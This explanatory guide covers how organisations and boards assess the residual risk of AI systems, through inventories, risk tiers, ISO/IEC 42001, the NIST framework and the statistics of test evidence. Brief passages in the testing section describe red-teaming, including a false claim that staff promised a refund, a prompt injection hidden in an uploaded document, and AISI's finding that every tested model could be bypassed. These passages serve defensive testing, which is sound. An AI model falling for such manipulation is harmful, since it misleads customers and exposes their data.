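# AI assurance and how boards judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable

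## What AI assurance and residual risk mean

AI assurance means gathering evidence about whether an AI system and its safety measures work as claimed, and reporting that evidence to the people who have to rely on it. Organisations do this before they put a system into use, and careful ones continue afterwards. Assurance never eliminates the risk entirely. The risk that remains once the safety measures are in place is called residual risk, and someone with authority, often a board of directors or an executive acting for it, has to decide whether to accept it.

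*Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide for businesses from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Measuring means collecting quantitative or qualitative data on how a system behaves. Evaluating means comparing those data with a benchmark, such as a technical standard or a regulation, and judging what risks follow. Communicating can take the form of an internal report, a dashboard, a public statement or, eventually, a certificate. DSIT calls the goal justified trust, meaning trust based on reliable evidence. People can easily trust AI without such evidence. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency NIST's guidance on AI, points out that people often assume AI systems are more objective than humans, whether or not they are.

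Risk assessment and audit overlap with assurance, and writers disagree about the boundaries. *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, found no common vocabulary. A risk assessment identifies what could go wrong and estimates how likely and how bad it would be. A team can do one in a workshop before any testing. An audit is an independent check of a system, or of the organisation around it, against a stated requirement. Assurance is the wider job of producing evidence that a decision-maker can use, and DSIT counts risk assessments and audits as assurance techniques. Legara, in *What boards should demand from AI*, uses the word only for the formal opinion that a qualified outsider issues at the end of an audit. That narrower sense suits a company that wants something to show investors, but it leaves out evidence from the company's own staff, which is much of what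 reaches a board. The broad sense is therefore better for following a decision from start to finish.

The table combines the techniques in DSIT's guide with those in DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a collection of case studies. The timings are DSIT's, except the one for risk assessment, which follows the Ada Lovelace Institute.

| Technique | What it does | When people use it |
|---|---|---|
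| Risk assessment | Identifies possible harms, their likelihood and their severity | Mostly before release, with later repeats |
| Impact assessment | Anticipates effects on equality, human rights, privacy or the environment | Scoping to live operation |
| Impact evaluation | Looks back at the effects a system has had | Live operation and retirement |
| Bias audit | Examines inputs and outputs for unfair bias | Development to live operation |
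| Compliance audit | Reviews adherence to internal policy, regulation and law | Every stage |
| Certification | Gives an independent body's word that a product, organisation or person meets a standard | Data gathering to live operation |
| Conformity assessment | Shows that a product meets specified requirements | Design to live operation |
| Performance testing | Measures a system against numerical requirements | Design to live operation |
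| Formal verification | Uses mathematical proof to establish that a system satisfies a requirement | Design to live operation |

No single technique is enough. In one of DSIT's examples, a bias audit finds that a system a company has trained to sift job applicants favours people from a certain area. This is a problem because home address can be linked to ethnicity, age or disability, and a test of overall accuracy could easily miss it. DSIT advises combining techniques, using fewer where little is at stake.

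Most of AI assurance is borrowed from older fields. The word "assurance" comes from accountancy, where outside auditors examine a company's accounts each year and give an opinion on them. Safety engineers contributed the safety case, a document in which the operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms justify running them. Banks contributed model validation, in which staff who did not build a credit or trading model test it before the bank relies on it. AI assurance does not yet have a settled profession. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) described the quality of the services on sale as unclear. A new British consortium is due to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework in its first year, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

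### The vocabulary of risk, through one chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Air Canada's actual policy ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the refund and did not get it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's words and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

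In a hypothetical example, an airline's customers ask a similar chatbot 50,000 refund questions a year. Without protective measures, it answers 2% of them wrong, which makes 1,000 wrong answers. If one in ten of the customers who receive a wrong answer acts on it and loses C$650, 100 people lose a total of C$65,000 a year. This is the inherent risk, meaning the risk before counting any protective measures.

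A control is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. The airline adds two. A filter blocks any answer about refunds that does not match the published policy, and a member of staff reviews the unusual cases. The airline expects these to stop 90% of the wrong answers, leaving 2 per 1,000. In practice, customers phrase things oddly, reviewers get tired, and the controls stop only 70%. That leaves 6 per 1,000, or 300 wrong answers, with 30 customers out of pocket and a cost of C$19,500. The residual risk is the second figure, because it reflects how well the controls actually work. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which adopts the vocabulary of ISO, the international standards body, word for word, warns that controls do not always have the effect people assume. In the Moffatt case, for example, the chatbot's reply contained a link to the page with the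 correct policy, which Air Canada might well have counted as a control. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

The C$19,500 is the customers' loss. The airline pays that much only if they all claim and win, and customers who never complain cost it almost nothing. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends asking "a risk to who?" of any risk assessment, and here the figure depends on whether the assessment covers the risk to customers or to the airline.

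To decide whether 6 wrong refund answers per 1,000 is too many, the airline starts from its risk appetite, which describes in broad terms the kind and amount of risk it is willing to take to reach its goals. Its board has said that it will accept small, correctable mistakes in automated service but does not want customers to lose money through them. That statement is too broad to compare with a test result, so the airline derives a risk tolerance from it, a specific limit of 4 wrong refund answers per 1,000, which a rate of 6 exceeds. People often use the two terms interchangeably, as the UK government's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021) observes, and ISO defines tolerance as a readiness to bear the residual risk, which does not require a number. But a numerical limit makes it easier to see when the risk is higher than the airline will accept.

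An acceptance criterion is a rule for deciding whether the organisation may accept a residual risk, fixed in advance so that nobody can change it once the results are in. The airline's criterion might allow the chatbot to run if the estimated error rate is below 4 per 1,000, the estimate rests on at least 5,000 real questions, and the airline repays anyone the chatbot misleads. It is harder to say how a board should choose 4 rather than 2 or 10. The chatbot would meet the error-rate limit if its controls worked as well as they looked on paper, but it fails with the controls as they work in practice.

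### The size of a risk and the quality of the evidence

Suppose the airline's project team had tried 20 refund questions before launch, found no mistakes and reported a low risk. The team could be right, but a chatbot with the true rate of 6 per 1,000 would answer 20 questions without a mistake almost nine times in ten, so the result is very weak evidence that the chatbot is within the limit. Suppose instead that the team had checked 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and found 60 wrong answers. The estimate would then be 6 per 1,000, give or take about 1.5, and that whole range is above the limit. This second report would give a higher risk than the first, but on much better evidence.

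The size of the remaining risk and the strength of the evidence for it are separate questions that call for different action. If the evidence is weak, it is usually sensible to gather more, or to release the system to a few customers while staff watch closely. If the evidence is strong and the risk is over the limit, more testing will only confirm this, and the airline needs better controls or no chatbot. A single green, amber or red rating for each system hides the difference, and the 20-question chatbot would probably be rated green. NIST similarly cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not make it either high or low. Even a well-measured figure covers only the harms that somebody thought to look for, but a note to ISO's definition of residual risk says it can include risks nobody has identified.

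### Who does what

Directors are badly placed to find this out for themselves. They meet a few times a year, often have other jobs, and depend on managers for most of what they know. *The Three Lines Model*, an explainer from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), therefore starts from the premise that a board can ask management how things are going but also needs confirmation from someone independent of management. The current form of the model (IIA, 2020) divides the work into three roles.

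The first line runs the service and manages its risks. At the airline, this means the customer-service managers and the team that maintains the chatbot. The second line consists of specialists in risk, compliance or security who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line consists of internal auditors, who check the work of the other two and answer to the board. All three work at the same time. The IIA treats the second line as part of management and never fully independent, even when the chief risk officer reports straight to the board. Internal auditors can lose their independence too. If one of them helped design the refund filter, that auditor cannot give assurance on it, and the board has to get that check from somebody else.

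The board sets the risk appetite, delegates the running of the organisation to executives and oversees how they manage risk. It may delegate detailed review to a committee, usually one for audit or risk, which reads the reports and questions the people who wrote them. Executives put the controls in place, fund them and report on them. External auditors add an outside view, sometimes because a regulator requires it. British government departments divide the work in much the same way. Under the UK government's *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the board determines the appetite, the accounting officer (normally the department's permanent head) establishes the overall approach to risk, and an audit and risk assurance committee advises and scrutinises.

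### The process from start to finish

The steps below are in logical order. Before a first launch there are no live data, so the airline has to estimate, compare and decide using test evidence alone, then repeat all three once monitoring has produced live data.

1. The airline lists its AI systems, with the purpose and owner of each, and ranks them by the harm they could do. The refund chatbot ranks above a tool that suggests subject lines for marketing emails.
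2. Staff test the system. They put refund questions with known answers to the chatbot and count the mistakes.
3. The team writes an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. When the subject is safety, people call it a safety case.
4. People who did not build the system check the argument and the controls. They look for operating effectiveness, meaning that a control worked in practice over a period and was not merely well designed. A good filter that someone switched off for two weeks in March fails this check. An outside auditor may add a conclusion with a stated level of assurance, which is how confident the auditor is, given the access and the work behind it.
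5. After release, staff monitor the system through key risk indicators, regularly reported measures with set limits that warn when risk is moving towards or past tolerance. The airline might sample refund answers every week and raise a warning at 3 errors per 1,000, before the rate reaches 4.
6. Analysts estimate the residual risk from all this evidence and state how sure they are. They may also work out the marginal risk, the risk that the system adds compared with a baseline. If call-centre staff get 5 refund questions in 1,000 wrong, a chatbot that gets 6 wrong adds 1.
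7. The risk team compares the estimate with the tolerance and applies the acceptance criterion.
8. A named person or body decides. The choices include ordering more controls, narrowing what the chatbot may answer, switching it off, or going ahead. A recorded decision to go ahead with a known residual risk is a risk acceptance.
9. The airline reviews the decision on a fixed date, and sooner if the model, the refund policy or the error rate changes.

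## Listing AI systems and ranking them by risk

The airline cannot test or approve a chatbot that its risk team doesn't know about, so its first job is to make and maintain an inventory of every AI system in use.

Systems that the airline built or bought are easy to find because they leave contracts, budgets and project files. AI features inside existing software are harder to find. A supplier might add automatic summaries to the airline's customer-records system, and an administrator can switch them on without buying anything, so the purchasing department may not know. Somebody has to check each major product's settings and ask the suppliers what they have added. Agents, which are AI systems that can act, for example by sending messages or changing records, need accounts and permissions. The IT department can look for them among the accounts with access to bookings and payments.

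Staff also use AI tools without approval, which is known as shadow AI. A claims handler might paste customers' letters into a personal chatbot account to summarise them. The airline can detect some of this from network logs and expense claims, but not what people do on their own phones. It has to ask staff about that, and they will answer more honestly if they won't be punished for admitting it.

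Few organisations seem to have a complete list. PA Consulting's *AI inventory essentials*, a February 2026 report with the law firm Davis Polk and the software company OneTrust, found that 7% of 70 organisations had fully implemented an inventory, while 90% expected their uses of AI to more than double. Larridin, which sells software for measuring AI use, surveyed over 350 senior leaders at companies with at least 1,000 staff in 2026 and found that 38% had a complete inventory. Optro, another vendor, reported that 25% of enterprises had full visibility of their AI.

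These surveys differed in their questions and respondents, and the 7% figure represents only five of 70 organisations. OneTrust, Larridin and Optro also sell products to companies with this problem, so they have a reason to publicise low figures. But leaders can report only the gaps they know about, so even 38% may be too high. The Daily Star's *Most companies can't control their own AI, survey finds* reports on a survey of 235 senior security leaders in the US and UK. Of these leaders, 75% had found unapproved AI tools in their systems. AI had access to core business systems at 71% of the organisations, but only 16% governed that access effectively.

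### What an inventory entry contains

An entry should cover one use of a system, which is not always the same as one piece of software. The airline may have a single licence for a writing assistant that marketing staff use for slogans and the medical team uses to summarise pilots' health records. Those uses carry very different risks and need separate entries. The entry for the refund chatbot might look like this:

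| Field | Refund chatbot |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of customer service, by name |
| Purpose | Answers questions about the published refund rules; must not promise exceptions |
| Data | The refund policy, customers' messages, booking references |
| People affected | Customers who ask 50,000 refund questions a year, some of them recently bereaved |
| Autonomy | Replies without prior approval, except in unusual cases; cannot make payments or change bookings |
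| Supplier | The company that provides the model, the version in use and a contact for faults |
| Controls | Policy filter and staff review, with the date and result of the last test of each |
| Last review | Date, reviewer, tier and date of the next review |

Each system in the inventory needs one named owner. In Larridin's survey, 58% of organisations gave unclear or fragmented ownership as their main barrier to measuring how well their AI performs. PA Consulting recommends a committee that shares accountability among legal, security and data staff, so that the whole job does not fall on IT. That makes sense for the inventory as a whole, but one person still has to be able to switch each system off, even at a weekend.

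The entry should also record the system's limits. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, has written a framework to help its examiners judge how banks use AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what a system is not meant to do, who or what may start it, which data and systems it may reach, and when a person must step in. The framework does not bind banks, but these details can help any company notice later that a system goes beyond what its entry describes.

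Companies often know little about the AI systems they buy. In a survey that the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2025) launched in India, only 22% of companies carried out AI-specific checks on their suppliers. NIST warns that a supplier may measure risk differently from its customer, or not disclose how it measures it. The airline therefore cannot just copy a supplier's "low risk" rating into its own inventory, especially as the supplier may have had a different use in mind.

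### Sorting systems into tiers

Organisations can't test every system thoroughly, so they sort their systems into tiers and put most of their effort into the riskiest. The OCC suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure, how much authority people have given them to act, and how closely humans oversee them. Technical sophistication is a poor guide to risk. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

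The airline could turn this into a scoring rule with four questions, each scored from 0 to 3:

| Score | Worst likely harm to one person | People affected each year | Human checking | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Annoyance | Under 100 | A person checks every output | Immediate |
| 1 | Loss of up to C$1,000 | 100 to 9,999 | A person checks most outputs | Takes days |
| 2 | Loss of a job or a larger sum | 10,000 to 999,999 | Most outputs take effect unchecked | Takes months |
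| 3 | Injury or death | A million or more | The system takes actions on its own | Impossible |

A total of 0 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 12 is high. The refund chatbot scores 1 for harm, 2 for people affected, 2 for checking and 1 for undoing a mistake. Its total of 6 makes it medium risk. The score for undoing a mistake assumes that the airline repays misled customers promptly, which Air Canada did not do for Moffatt. The tool that suggests subject lines for marketing emails scores 3 for people affected, because it reaches over a million. It scores 0 on everything else, because a member of staff chooses the line and a bad one does little harm. Its total of 3 makes it low risk.

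Adding up scores can understate a serious risk. Suppose the airline has a tool that suggests what to do when a passenger falls ill in flight. Crews use it 60 times a year, and a doctor on the ground checks every suggestion. It scores 3 for harm, 0 for people affected, 0 for checking and 3 for undoing a mistake, which also totals 6. A possible death therefore ranks no higher than a large number of small refund errors. To prevent this, the airline adds a rule that any system scoring 3 for harm goes into the high tier, whatever its total.

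Human checking is also a problem, because it is a control. If the airline counts it without evidence, an untested control can lower a system's tier and exempt the system from the tests that would show whether the control works. For example, a doctor with two minutes and poor radio reception may approve whatever the tool suggests. The airline should count human checking only if it knows that reviewers have time to check properly and the authority to say no.

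The tier then determines how much work the system gets and who has to approve it. For the airline, a sensible arrangement would be:

| Tier | Testing | Reviewer | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The owner tries typical cases and reads the supplier's documents | The owner's manager | Head of department |
| Medium | Staff run a large set of cases with known answers, then a limited live trial | Risk specialists from outside the department | The executive in charge of the service |
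| High | The medium-tier tests, plus deliberate attempts to make the system fail and separate results for vulnerable groups | Specialists who had no part in building it; internal auditors check the main controls | An executive risk committee, which reports its decision to the board |

### How a system ends up in too low a tier

A score describes a system as it was on the day somebody filled in the form. Suppose the airline pilots a tool that ranks applicants for cabin-crew jobs, with 80 applicants at one airport and a recruiter who reads every application anyway. The tool scores 2 for harm, 0 for people affected, 0 for checking and 2 for undoing a mistake. Its total of 4 puts it in the low tier. Recruiters like it, and other airports start using it. A year later it ranks 12,000 applicants, and recruiters read only the top 500 applications. It now scores 2 on every question, a total of 8,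 and belongs in the high tier, but the inventory still lists it as a small pilot that needs only the owner's tests.

The refund chatbot's score could change just as much overnight. If the airline lets it pay refunds and cancel bookings without human approval, its score for checking rises from 2 to 3. A wrongly cancelled family holiday could cost more than C$1,000 and take months to put right, so the scores for harm and for undoing a mistake both rise to 2. The total goes from 6 to 9. The model and the chat window may be the same as before, and the team that made the change may see it as a minor upgrade.

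Each entry should record the assumptions behind the score and, for each assumption, what would trigger a new score. A rule to reassess after any "significant change" is not enough, because the people making a change rarely think of it as significant. For the recruitment tool, the airline could require a new score as soon as the tool has ranked 100 applicants or recruiters stop reading every application. For the chatbot, any new permission to pay, cancel or send would trigger one. Owners also have a reason to score their own systems low, since a low tier means less work and a faster launch. The risk team should therefore check the scores itself, including a sample of those in the low tier.

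### ISO/IEC 42001 step by step

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) has the same text. Organisations of any size that develop, supply or use AI can use the standard, and outside auditors can certify them against it. They must document the data, tools, computing resources and people behind their AI systems, which is hardly possible without a list of those systems, although the standard does not separately require an inventory.

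The organisation starts by setting risk criteria, which separate acceptable from unacceptable risks and would include the airline's limit on wrong refund answers. In the risk assessment, staff identify what could go wrong, work out the consequences for the organisation, individuals and society, and estimate the likelihood where they can. They then compare the results with the criteria and decide which risks to deal with first. The method has to produce consistent and comparable results when people repeat it. If customer service scores the chatbot 6 and the risk team scores it 9, the organisation needs to improve the method.

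A separate impact assessment focuses on how the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and societies. The team considers effects on people's legal position, opportunities in life, wellbeing and human rights, paying particular attention to groups such as children, elderly people and workers. It also considers wider effects, such as those on the environment or elections. For the refund chatbot, the team should consider bereaved customers here, because an assessment of the airline's own losses would probably miss them. The findings feed into the risk assessment, so it makes sense to do the impact assessment first, although it comes later in the text. ISO/IEC 42005, a companion standard from 2025, gives guidance on impact assessments.

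The next step is risk treatment, in which the organisation decides what to do about each risk and which controls it needs. It checks its choices against a reference list of 38 controls to avoid missing any it needs. It does not have to use all 38, and it adds others where necessary. The organisation then sets out the necessary controls in a statement of applicability, with its reasons for including or excluding each one. The airline would include event logs and supplier checks. It could reasonably exclude the control on managing data for AI development, because the supplier developed the model. Excluding the control on data quality would be a mistake, because the chatbot takes its answers from the refund policy, and even an excellent model would give wrong answers from an out-of-date copy.

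"Designated management" must then approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risks. The standard does not define who this is or set a maximum for the risk they may accept, so a company could follow every step and still knowingly accept a risk that most outsiders would consider far too high. After approval, the organisation must check that the treatment works and revise it if it does not, as the airline would have to do with its refund controls. It must also repeat the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are expected.

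### The NIST framework and the missing tolerance

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) covers many of the same topics, but it is voluntary and reads more like a list of desirable results than a procedure. Its four parts are Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (the system's purpose and setting), Measure (testing and monitoring) and Manage (decisions about the risks).

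A comparison on NIST's website matches the framework, item by item, with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The NIST framework explicitly includes an inventory, while the nearest match in the ISO draft is the documentation of resources. The NIST framework also links tolerance to residual risk more explicitly. An organisation determines and documents its risk tolerances under Map, shows that the residual risk is within them under Measure, and decides whether to proceed and documents the residual risks to customers and users under Manage. The Manage part defines residual risk as the sum of all "unmitigated" risks, which a careless reader could take to exclude any risk that already has a control, such as the errors that get past the refund chatbot's filter.

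NIST is revising the framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 still covers misinformation and greenhouse gas emissions, but a company that relies only on the NIST framework may in future not be prompted to consider them.

Neither text gives a board the number it needs, and NIST states that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". There are good reasons not to, because an acceptable error rate for email subject lines has no bearing on advice about medical emergencies, and what people will tolerate changes with laws and customs. NIST tells organisations to follow existing rules in their sector and, where there are none, to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. It concedes that the framework may not yet be usable where nobody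 has worked out how to specify a tolerance.

NAIAC (2023), a committee that advised the White House on AI, concluded that the federal government would need to define the risk tolerance to use NIST's framework. Unless a regulator sets a tolerance, a company sets its own, even though much of the harm may fall on its customers and a looser limit is usually cheaper. However, NIST does say that if severe harm is already happening, significant harm is imminent or there is a risk of catastrophe, the organisation should safely halt development and deployment until it can manage the risk sufficiently.

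## Testing a system, and what test results can show

The refund chatbot is a medium-risk system, so it needs a large test with known answers and a limited live trial. Testers can also use other methods, and each reveals different problems.

### The main kinds of test

The most basic test measures accuracy on representative cases. The airline draws a random sample of refund questions that customers have asked, someone who knows the policy writes the correct answers, and staff count how often the chatbot gets one wrong. This estimates the error rate in ordinary use. The test can easily miss a rare failure, and the average may hide large differences between customers.

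Testers look for those differences by measuring results separately for each affected group. Suppose the 10,000 conversations that the airline checked included 500 with bereaved travellers, who received 20 of the 60 wrong answers. That is 40 wrong answers per 1,000 conversations, compared with about 4 per 1,000 for everyone else.

In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail. A red-teamer might tell the chatbot that a member of staff has already promised a refund and ask it to confirm the promise in writing. If this works, the airline knows that the failure can happen and how much effort it takes, but not how often ordinary customers will run into it. Red-teamers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found every system they tested vulnerable to some kind of bypass, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute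 gives clearest picture yet*. The time they needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, which is a big improvement but not enough to stop a determined attacker.

A red-team exercise that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the red-teamers may not be very good. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends measuring how often the same exercise succeeds against a system known to have the flaw they are looking for. In one of Kaur's illustrations, the exercise succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single unsuccessful exercise is therefore nine times as likely with an acceptable system as with an unsafe one. If the exercise succeeds 85% of the time against an acceptable system, the ratio drops to 1.5, and an unsuccessful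 exercise is only weak evidence that the system is acceptable.

Security tests cover the whole installation, including the accounts, databases and other software around the model. Testers check whether one customer can obtain another's booking details, whether the chatbot's account can reach records it does not need, and whether instructions hidden in an uploaded document can change what the chatbot does. These tests matter more as the airline gives the chatbot more permissions, because anyone who takes control of a chatbot that can cancel bookings can cancel them too.

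Trials with users show what people do with a system's output. The airline can let a few hundred customers use the chatbot and see how many act on a wrong answer. It can also slip known mistakes into the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch, which tests the human check as well as the model. A more cautious option is a silent trial, in which the system runs on live data but nobody sees its answers. Mistakes then do no harm, but the airline doesn't learn how people would react to them.

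### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers run n trials and see no failures. The true failure rate, p, may still be above zero, as with the airline's 20-question test. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance of getting through all n without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

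(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who might conclude that an operation was safe because they had not yet had a disaster with it.

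If people use a system two million times a year and testers find no failures in 3,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, the system would fail 2,000 times a year. The true rate may well be lower, but a system that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing this test, so the testers can rule that rate out only if they accept a 5% risk of being wrong. The probability that the true rate is below 0.1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the test.

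The table shows how quickly the number of trials grows. The first four counts come from Kaur, and the last comes from *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026).

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean, independent trials needed | Failures a year at that rate, over two million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 20 |
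| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 0.002 |

Supporting a claim that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Many published tests are far too small for that. Kaur looked at eight widely used sets of test questions for AI models. Seven were large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but none could rule out 1 in 1,000. A model that produces harmful output once in every 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of completing AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts, without a failure.

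The same clean test result can be strong evidence about a common harm but almost worthless for a rare one. If a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 clean answers are about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. If the rate is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000, the same result is only about 1.03 times as likely at the lower rate, so it should hardly change a board's mind.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* describes a way to reduce the number of trials needed to show that a failure rate is extremely low. A mathematical proof rules out failure for most inputs, and testers sample only the rest. If the proof covers all but a thousandth of the uses, about 3 million trials from the rest would provide as much evidence as 3 billion without the proof. Proving anything about a language model's answers to free text is much harder. The airline could get some of the benefit by making the chatbot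 quote the refund policy word for word, but it would still have to test whether the chatbot quotes the right part.

A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. The airline's limit is 4 wrong refund answers per 1,000, and 750 correct answers in a row would be enough to support it. But a chatbot with a true error rate of 1 per 1,000 has only a 47% chance of answering 750 questions without a mistake. A larger test that allows some mistakes works better. With 5,000 questions, the airline could pass any chatbot that makes no more than 12 mistakes. A chatbot exactly at the limit would pass about 4% of the time, and one with an error rate of 1 per 1,000 would almost always pass.

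The airline should compare both the best estimate and the upper bound with its limit. If the chatbot makes 19 mistakes in 5,000 questions, the best estimate is 3.8 per 1,000, just under the limit, but the 95% upper bound is about 5.6, which is over it.

The formula also works for individual groups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, applies it separately to patients of different ages and genders. If only 50 of the airline's test conversations involved customers using a screen reader, and none went wrong, the error rate for those customers could still be nearly 6%.

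After a test finds a mistake, the team will want to fix it and test again. The second test needs a fresh sample of questions. A clean result on the original questions would be much weaker evidence than a clean first run, because the team has seen them and may have fixed only those cases.

### Dependent and unrepresentative trials

Test questions are often not independent. Testers who need 3,000 refund questions quickly might write 120 and have software turn each into 25 slightly different versions. A chatbot that gets one version right will probably get the others right too, so the 3,000 results contain less information than results from 3,000 separately written questions would.

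Kaur gives a standard correction, dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. m is the number of versions of each question, and ρ measures how closely the results for those versions agree, from 0 if unrelated to 1 if always the same. With 25 versions and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 questions then count as about 880, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%, or 6,800 failures a year over two million uses. If ρ were 1, the testers would in effect have asked 120 questions. The correction is approximate, but dependence of this kind always weakens a clean result.

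Test results also depend on what testers count as a trial. An expert red-teamer who sends a chatbot a hundred messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. Kaur also describes a test of Claude 2 by its developer, Anthropic, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but reported only the number of prompts. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, even though responses are what users receive.

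Unrepresentative questions are a worse problem, because more trials can't make up for them. Suppose the airline tests its chatbot only with questions in well-written English, and the chatbot fails whenever a customer mixes English and French. Even a million trials without a failure would put no limit on the failure rate among real customers, because the tests never include questions that mix the two languages. The bound applies to real use only if the test questions resemble real ones, and the airline has to check that they do.

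Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. But the real messages came from ordinary use, and the test prompts may be closer to what real attackers write. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

Testers can sometimes find rare failures with fewer trials by choosing an unrepresentative sample. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) observed that language models' failures follow patterns, and used a method that learns which kinds of school mathematics problem three small models fail most often and concentrates testing there. The airline could likewise ask extra questions about bereavement fares and tickets booked through agents. To estimate the overall error rate, it would have to weight the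 results by how often customers ask such questions, or the estimate would be too high.

### A sepsis model at its supplier and at a hospital

Hundreds of US hospitals have used a model from Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. University of Michigan researchers checked the model against nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The usual measure is how often the model gives a higher risk score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing would score 50%. Epic's fact sheet gave a figure of 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

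The Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). It still raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all patients, so staff might well have learned to ignore the alerts. It identified only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed, according to MedCity News (2021).

Epic disputed the study, and much of the disagreement was about what to count. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. But one of them accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The Michigan team also left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, and a doctor who orders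 antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert after that point may improve the model's measured performance without helping the patient.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. The new version scored 82% to 92% on the same measure, compared with 65% to 84% for the old one. Epic's own tests had given 83% to 86%, so its figures were fairly accurate this time.

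The results still varied a lot between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would need an alert threshold of 14 out of 100, and another would need 37. If the first health system used the second's threshold, it would miss many more patients. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert went on to develop sepsis. The study also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because they began in the first hour, before a blood count was available. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the model locally. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

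The airline could make the same mistake with its chatbot. If the supplier counted an answer as correct whenever it linked to the right policy page, the chatbot that misled Moffatt would have passed. The airline needs to ask how the supplier defined an error, then repeat the test with its own policy and customers' questions.

### Other reasons why results may not carry over

Conditions change after a test. The airline might rewrite its refund policy, the supplier might update the model, or a storm might bring in thousands of customers with questions that hardly anyone asked before. Measurements can detect some of these changes, but only once the system is in live use.

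Some tests are too easy to distinguish between models. If two chatbots answer 496 and 497 out of 500 questions correctly, the airline has no good reason to prefer the second. Even large differences in safety are hard to detect when failures are rare. Kaur calculates that if one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Harder questions can distinguish between the models with fewer trials, but the scores then no longer show how often each model fails in ordinary use.

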